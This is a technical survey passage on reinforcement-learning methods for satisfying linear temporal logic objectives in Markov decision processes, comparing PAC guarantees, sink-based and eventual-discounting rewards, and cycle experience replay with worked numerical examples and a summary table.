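Suppose there are ten states in a row. Each has a single action, which moves the agent forward with probability β = 0.1 and otherwise returns it to the start. After the tenth state is a junction with two actions, one leading to the goal and the other to a dead end. The task is F goal. An agent that knows the right action at the junction succeeds with probability 1, because it can keep trying until it reaches the junction.

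With a generative model, 51 draws from each of the ten states reveal all ten forward moves with probability 0.95, and one draw for each action at the junction shows which is right. That makes 512 draws. A learner with restarts has to reach the junction first, which takes ten lucky steps in a row. The expected number of steps is

$$\frac{\beta^{-10}-1}{1-\beta}\approx 1.1\times10^{10},$$

and every further state in the row multiplies it by about ten. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the learner needs about 11 million episodes to see the junction once. Restarting does not help, since a failed step already sends the agent back to the start.

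If a failed step were fatal instead, the learner would need about 10 billion episodes to reach the junction. It would lose almost nothing by giving up, because the choice there would change the probability of success by only $10^{-10}$, far below any reasonable tolerance. The exponential wait is an obstacle when the agent can retry for ever, because a choice that takes very long to reach can then determine whether the task succeeds.

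A learner with one unbroken run waits just as long and then gets only one try. If it picks the wrong action, it stays in the dead end and can never use what it has learned. No learner can succeed with probability above 1/2 in both this environment and the one with the two actions swapped. Guarantees for a single run therefore need conditions that make mistakes reversible, such as the communicating environments and absolute liveness tasks of Kazemi and colleagues.

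Logged data can still support a guarantee for the actions the log covers. In the earlier example with 100 states, four actions and β = 0.01, 1,353 draws from each state-action pair were enough to find every transition with probability 0.95. A learner can delete all pairs with fewer records than that and compute the accepting components of the rest. With probability 0.95 these components have no leak, but the best policy may use an action that hardly appears in the log. A worse problem arises if the recorder stops when the machine breaks, or if someone has removed the failed runs, because the log then contains no failures, however long it is.

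### What a learner with restarts has to know

The impossibility theorem applies even to learners with a generative model, so it also applies to learners with restarts. PAC methods for restarts avoid it by assuming some knowledge of the environment.

According to Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, a 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu learns from sampled runs but must be given the support, meaning which transitions have nonzero probability. Such a learner can compute the accepting components before its first episode, accounting for every leak, however small. The number of samples it needs must still depend on the transition probabilities or on some measure of time. Suppose two actions both leave a state with probability $p$, but one leads to the goal in nine exits out of ten and the other in one out of ten. The support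 is the same for both, and the learner needs about $1/p$ tries to see a single exit.

Brázdil and colleagues (2014) and Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) assumed a known lower bound on the smallest transition probability, as the 2022 algorithm does. Both of their methods deal with reaching a target. Perez and colleagues report that the 2014 paper describes an extension to LTL and that the 2019 method could in principle be extended to it too.

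The 2019 method gives the user a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success. Palasamudram and colleagues, who build on it, subtract a margin from each observed frequency. After $n$ draws the margin is

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose that in 100 draws an action led to the target 70 times and to a dead end 30 times. With $\delta=0.05$ the margin is 0.136, and subtracting it from each observed frequency leaves 0.564 for the target and 0.164 for the dead end. The remaining probability of 0.272 could belong to any state. Counting it as failure gives a lower bound of 0.564, and counting it as success gives an upper bound of 0.836. With the same proportions in 10,000 draws, the bounds are 0.686 and 0.714.

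### Recurrence time

Perez and colleagues replace β with the ε-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a run shows its long-term behaviour. For a fixed policy, it is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of $T$ steps from the start visits every state of some recurrent class twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such time over all deterministic memoryless policies.

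Knowing $T$ gives a lower bound on any nonzero leak. If a machine breaks for good with probability $x$ per step, its recurrence time is about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/x$, because a run has to reach the broken state before it shows its final behaviour. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $T=1{,}000$, the leak is therefore either zero or at least about 0.0023, so a learner knows how long it has to look for one.

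Their algorithm, ω-PAC, adds an accepting sink to the product and repeats four steps:

1. In the model, send every state-action pair with fewer than $k$ records to the sink, and give the other pairs their observed frequencies.
2. Compute a policy that is optimal in this model.
3. Follow the policy for $T$ steps from the start and add the new records.
4. Stop if, within $T$ steps, the policy can use only pairs with $k$ records.

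Treating unfamiliar actions as certain successes makes the policy seek them out. Perez and colleagues prove that a policy is either close to optimal or has a substantial chance of meeting an unfamiliar pair within $T$ steps. They set

$$k=\left\lceil\frac12\left(\frac{|S|\,T}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}\right\rceil,$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions of the product. The returned policy is then within $6\varepsilon$ of the highest probability of satisfaction, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the number of steps during which the current policy is worse than $9\varepsilon$ from the optimum is at most of order $|S|^3|A|T^3/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors.

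The formal version of step 4 is too strict. It requires $k$ records for every action in the states the policy can reach, including actions the policy does not take. If the familiar actions already satisfy the task with probability 1, the policy need not try the others, so the loop may never end. The paper's proof uses the version above.

In a gridworld test, an agent had to visit two cells infinitely often without entering a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and $T$ was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million records per state-action pair, or 3.4 billion in all, to guarantee that the policy is within 0.3 of the optimum. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. A second experiment, with 20 runs for each of several values of $k$, also suggested that far fewer records are typically enough.

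A polynomial in $T$ can still be enormous. In the ten-state chain, $T$ is about 26 billion for ε = 0.1. A user who knows only β can use the paper's bound

$$T\le 2|S|\,\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/2)}{\ln(1-\beta^{|S|})},$$

which gives about $8\times10^{14}$ for the chain's 13 states. The maximum over policies also means that one very slow policy, which no sensible agent would use, raises $T$ for the whole environment.

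Palasamudram and colleagues mention another parameter, the expected conditional distance, which Svoboda and colleagues used in 2024. It is the average number of steps a run takes to reach the target, given that it reaches it. If successful runs of the best policy take 100 steps on average, then by Markov's inequality at most 5% of them take more than 2,000 steps. A deadline of 2,000 steps therefore lowers the probability of success by at most 0.05, and tasks with deadlines are PAC-learnable. For G safe, there is no moment of success from which to measure a distance, so the learner would first have to know the accepting components.

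### Guarantees in the limit

A learner without any of this knowledge can still approach the maximum probability of satisfying the task as it keeps learning. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, Le and colleagues gave the first such guarantee for LTL in 2024. They translate the task into a long-run average reward and solve a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1.

For reachability, Palasamudram and colleagues prove a stronger result with an algorithm that guesses the smallest transition probability. In stage $k$, it assumes that this probability is at least $2^{-k}$ and sets both the tolerance and the allowed chance of failure to $2^{-k}$. It runs as many episodes as these values require, usually following the previous stage's best actions but taking a random action with a fixed probability μ. It then merges the end components it has found, computes bounds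 as above and returns a deterministic memoryless policy.

Suppose the true smallest probability is 0.003, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9, and the second best with probability 0.7. From stage 9 onwards, the assumed smallest probability is below the true one, since $2^{-9}$ is about 0.002. The tolerance is also below 0.2, the gap between the two policies, so any policy within the tolerance is optimal. The probability that any stage from 9 onwards fails is at most $2^{-9}+2^{-10}+\cdots=2^{-8}$, or about 0.4%. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages return a suboptimal policy.

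In this example, the proof allows a probability of up to 0.4% that a bad policy appears after stage 9, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it sometimes describes that stage as the point after which only optimal policies appear. The last bad stage is finite but random, and the user has no test for whether it has passed. A regret guarantee for LTL by Majumdar and colleagues (2025) is weaker because it permits infinitely many suboptimal policies.

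Even a user who knew the structure of the environment could predict the decisive stage only very roughly. If all probabilities at a state-action pair are fractions with a common denominator of at most $D$, the value vectors of two deterministic memoryless policies are either equal or at least

$$(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\,2^{-2|S|}$$

apart. For four states, two actions and probabilities in tenths this is about $6\times10^{-24}$, so the tolerance is certain to be small enough only from stage 78. The number of episodes grows quickly as well. The proof bounds the chance that one episode shows a given transition from below by $(\mu 2^{-k}/|A|)^{|S|}$. In the 13-state chain, with μ = 0.1, that is about $3\times10^{-33}$ in stage 4.

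An implementation with practical adjustments did much better on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. The quality of its policies stopped changing at a median of stage 2. In the Dining Philosophers benchmark, the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so a user would have had a good policy long before any evidence that it was good. Some of the benchmarks are easy, such as Zeroconf, where the highest probability of reaching the target is 0 and every policy is therefore optimal.

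Palasamudram and colleagues argue that a guarantee for reachability immediately gives one for LTL, but this needs some care because the learner does not know which states form the accepting components. Recomputing the components in every stage would be enough. Once the assumed probability is low enough, with probability 1 the learner misses a transition in only finitely many stages, and its components are correct after the last of these.

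### Rewarding visits to accepting states

Model-free methods do not estimate transition probabilities. Q-learning, for example, stores only an estimate of how good each action is in each state and updates it after every step. These methods need a reward, and the obvious choice is 1 for each visit to an accepting state, with an ordinary discount.

This can favour the wrong policy. In an example by Voloshin and colleagues from 2023, action A leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The discounted totals are $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ for A and $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ for B. With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 they are about 50 and 90, so the learner prefers B, although A never fails. Voloshin and colleagues claim that the learner prefers B for every γ once α exceeds 1/2. The threshold is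 actually $1/(1+\gamma)$, but their conclusion still holds, because for every positive γ there is an α below 1 that exceeds it.

Hahn and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a sink state. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$ and otherwise follows its original distribution. The learner maximises the probability of reaching the sink. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, however rarely they occur. A run with only $n$ accepting transitions fails the task but can still have a high probability of reaching the sink, $1-\zeta^n$.

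Eventual discounting, which Voloshin and colleagues introduced in 2023, pays 1 at each accepting visit and applies the discount γ only at those visits, not at the steps between them. A run with $n$ accepting visits earns

$$1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying this by $1-\gamma$ gives the probability of reaching the sink when ζ = γ. The two methods therefore rank policies identically, but the learner gets a single random success with the sink and a steady series of rewards with eventual discounting.

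Both work only when the parameter is close enough to 1. For example, a loop may pass an accepting state once per round but fail permanently with some small probability before each visit. Its true probability of satisfying the task is 0. The alternative succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise fails at once.

| ζ or γ | Score of loop, leak 0.01 | Score of loop, leak 10⁻⁶ | Score of alternative | Mean accepting visits before the sink, without a leak |
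|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.908 | 0.99999 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.9999 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.090 | 0.999 | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.4 | 10,000 |

With a leak of 0.01, the ranking is right once ζ reaches about 0.993, but with a leak of $10^{-6}$ it is wrong in every row. With the smaller leak, a user who raises ζ step by step until the policy stops changing would see no change and would keep the loop.

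Hahn and colleagues prove that a sufficient threshold always exists. A value of ζ suffices if $(1-\zeta)f$ is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, where $f$ is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles. For the leak of 0.01, $f$ is 99 and the condition is ζ > 0.996. For the leak of $10^{-6}$, the condition is roughly ζ > 0.9999996, and the learner would need millions of accepting visits to reach the sink. Both $f$ and the gap depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so the method has no PAC guarantee.

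If some policy satisfies the task with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, because only such policies score exactly 1. Such a policy exists in 19 of the 21 models on which Hahn and colleagues tested the method. Estimation errors can still hide the difference between policies. In one of these models, one action leads through many accepting transitions to certain failure, while the alternative always succeeds. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps with a low ζ, Q-learning estimated the same value for both actions, and choosing between them at random satisfied the task with probability 0.5. With a higher ζ, Q-learning selected the correct action, and at ζ = 0.9999 it also estimated the bad action's value correctly as 0.

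For eventual discounting, Voloshin and colleagues bound the loss of satisfaction probability by $2\ln(1/\gamma)$ times $O$, the largest expected number of accepting visits on failing runs. Their inequalities give a bound half as large, which is 0.099 for the loop with leak 0.01 and γ = 0.999. In an infinite class of policies, $O$ can be infinite, for instance if an agent can take a leaky action with arbitrarily small probability, and the bound then gives no information. Voloshin and colleagues reply that computers store numbers with finite precision and so have finitely many policies. This makes $O$ finite, but it may be so large that no usable γ is close enough to 1 for the bound to be informative.

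Rewards that arrive only at accepting states are also hard to find. The 2023 paper therefore reuses each recorded run as if the automaton had started in a different state or had jumped at a different moment. This sped up learning in every test environment except a driving simulator.

### Cycle experience replay

None of these model-free methods has a separate cost. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, add one in the form of an ordinary discounted reward, for environments with continuous states and actions. Let $R_\pi$ be the expected discounted reward of a policy and $V_\pi$ its value under eventual discounting. The aim is the highest $R_\pi$ among the policies with the highest $V_\pi$. The learner maximises the sum

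$$R_\pi+w\,V_\pi,$$

where $w$ is a weight that the paper calls λ. It weighs the task against the reward, whereas λ in the 2022 objective weighs the long-run cost against the cost of the route. Unlike the 2022 objective, $R_\pi$ also counts failing runs, but like any discounted sum it gives little weight to the distant future.

Suppose every policy that misses the highest $V$ misses it by more than ε, and rewards per step lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. Then the maximiser of the sum also solves the original problem if

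$$w>\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},$$

where γ is the discount for the reward. A policy that falls short on the task loses more than $w\varepsilon$ and can gain at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ elsewhere. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the weight has to exceed 1,000.

As with the threshold $\lambda^*$ of the 2022 paper, such a gap exists for a finite set of policies but usually disappears with randomised policies or continuous actions. Its absence is sometimes harmless. But suppose that steering closer to a forbidden region by an amount $q$ raises the reward by $q$ and lowers the task's value by $q^2$. The best choice is then $q=1/(2w)$, which is positive for every finite weight $w$, so the agent always gives up some of the task's value, though a large weight makes the loss small. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that users often cannot check the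 gap, and treat the weight as a setting to tune.

Cycle experience replay addresses the scarcity of task rewards. Before learning starts, a program lists the routes through the automaton, without unnecessary loops, from the initial state to an accepting state and from one accepting state to the next. A route with $m$ transitions gives a reward of $1/m$ for each transition, at most once between visits to accepting states. When a run reaches an accepting state or ends, the program assigns rewards using the route that gives the highest total.

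In the paper's example, a point in the plane must keep visiting red, yellow and green regions forever and avoid a blue one. One run visits red and then green before it ends. For this run, a route that requires all three regions at the same moment gives a reward of 0, a route with red first and then yellow and green together gives 1/2, and the route red, green, yellow gives 2/3. The program uses the last route because its reward is the highest. Eventual discounting alone would give this run no reward. Rewarding each transition only once prevents an agent from collecting rewards in a loop that never reaches an accepting state.

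Each completed round gives a total reward of exactly 1, so the guarantee resembles the one for eventual discounting. Let $M$ bound the time of the last accepting visit on failing runs. If the discount for the task is at least $(1-\epsilon)^{1/(M+1)}$, then $1-\gamma$ times the shaped value differs from the probability of satisfaction by at most ε. For ε = 0.01 and $M=1{,}000$, the discount has to be about 0.99999. The lemma about the best policy omits the factor $1-\gamma$, but its proof includes it, and a policy that maximises the shaped value alone satisfies the task with probability within ε of the maximum. This result applies to an exact maximiser, and it does not guarantee that a neural network will find one or bound the number of episodes it would need.

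For difficult environments, Shah and colleagues also reward progress towards the next transition. If a route has three transitions and the robot reduces its distance to the next region by a tenth of the possible range, it receives a reward of 1/30. The total reward for a completed round is then no longer exactly 1, because it depends on where the robot starts. The proof does not cover this version.

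The experiments used it in two of three environments. In FlatWorld, the point visits its three regions, and small purple patches give extra reward. In ZonesEnv, a simulated robot goes round four coloured regions and loses reward in hazardous areas. In ButtonsEnv, the robot has to press two buttons infinitely often without touching moving obstacles. Shah and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, from five random seeds, and evaluated the best ones over 50 longer runs. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run, with the average reward in brackets.

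| Training signal for the task | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle experience replay | 2.0 (45.3) | 1.8 (−27.8) | 2.6 (30.4) |
| Eventual discounting with the 2023 replay | 0.0 (103.4) | 0.0 (−3.8) | 0.0 (118.8) |
| The same, trained without the extra reward | 0.8 (30.8) | 0.0 (−2.7) | 0.6 (13.2) |
| TLTL, a score for the whole run | not tested | 0.0 (−4.0) | 0.0 (9.6) |
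| BHNR, another quantitative score | not tested | 0.0 (−0.8) | 0.0 (35.8) |

Cycle experience replay was the only method to reach accepting states repeatedly in all three environments. The other methods earned more reward in several cases by ignoring the task. Two or three visits to accepting states per run are good evidence that the agent has learned a repeatable loop, but they do not measure the probability that it will repeat the loop forever.

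In FlatWorld, an agent trained on the task alone made 2.2 accepting visits and earned a reward of 27.4, while one trained on the joint objective made 2.0 visits and earned 45.3, so the extra reward did change the agent's route. With the weight set to $w=100$, the agent made no accepting visits and earned 62.7. With $w=300$ it made 2.0 visits and earned 37.2, and with $w=400$ it made 2.1 and earned 34.3, so raising the weight further changed little once it was high enough for the agent to learn the task.

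For a task such as FG a, the method offers no advantage without a measure of how close a is to being true, because there are hardly any intermediate transitions to reward. Listing all routes could also take a long time for large automata, although Shah and colleagues saw no significant slowdown in their tests.

### Priors and derivatives

Bayes-adaptive learning replaces a fixed bound such as β with a prior distribution over transition probabilities. Hau and Abate combined it with temporal-logic tasks in 2026. The agent updates the distribution after each step and accounts for its uncertainty when planning, so it can weigh what it could learn from an action against the risk of reaching a dead end. This suits a single run, but the result is best only on average over the prior.

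For long-run tasks, the prior has to specify which transitions may be impossible. Suppose the prior for a machine's leak is uniform between 0 and 1. After $n$ safe steps, the predicted probability of $m$ more is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$, which tends to 0 as $m$ grows, so the agent believes that G safe will fail with probability 1, whatever it has seen. If the prior instead gives probability 1/2 to a leak of exactly zero and keeps the rest uniform, the agent's belief in permanent safety after 999 safe steps is about 0.999.

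A differentiable simulator returns the next state and the derivative of that state with respect to the action, so a program can calculate which small change in steering would bring a robot closer to a region. Labels such as "in the region" switch abruptly from false to true, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere and the designer has to substitute a smooth quantity such as distance. A policy that does well on the substitute may still violate the formula. Derivatives with respect to actions also give no information about a rare random failure that the simulator has not yet produced.

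### Access, knowledge and guarantees compared

In the table, "no sample bound" means that the guarantee covers the best policy for the modified objective but not how long a learner needs to find it.

| Method | Access | Prior knowledge | Cost or reward optimised as well? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL Constrained Planning | generative model | β | yes, route and long-run cost | PAC for satisfaction; for cost only under further conditions |
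| Fu and Topcu | restarts | support | no | PAC |
| Brázdil and colleagues; Ashok and colleagues | restarts | β | no | PAC for reaching a target |
| Perez and colleagues | restarts | ε-recurrence time | no | PAC, within 6ε |
| Svoboda and colleagues | restarts | expected conditional distance | no | PAC for reaching a target |
| Le and colleagues | sampled runs | none | no | probability of satisfaction converges to the maximum |
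| Palasamudram and colleagues | restarts | none | no | with probability 1, only optimal policies after some finite stage, for reaching a target |
| Sink of Hahn and colleagues | restarts | threshold for ζ, unless some policy succeeds with probability 1 | no | optimal policy; no sample bound |
| Eventual discounting of Voloshin and colleagues | restarts | bound on accepting visits in failing runs | no | near-optimal satisfaction; no sample bound |
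| Cycle experience replay of Shah and colleagues | restarts | the same kind of bound, and a gap between policies | yes, discounted reward | near-optimal satisfaction; no sample bound |
| Kazemi and colleagues | one unbroken run | communicating environment, suitable penalties | yes, average reward | highest probability of satisfaction and near-optimal reward; no sample bound |
| Bayes-adaptive planning | one unbroken run or restarts | prior over transition probabilities | possible | best on average over the prior, if planning is exact |
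| Deleting rarely recorded actions | logged data | β | possible | no leaks in the components, with probability 1 − δ; no comparison with the optimum |
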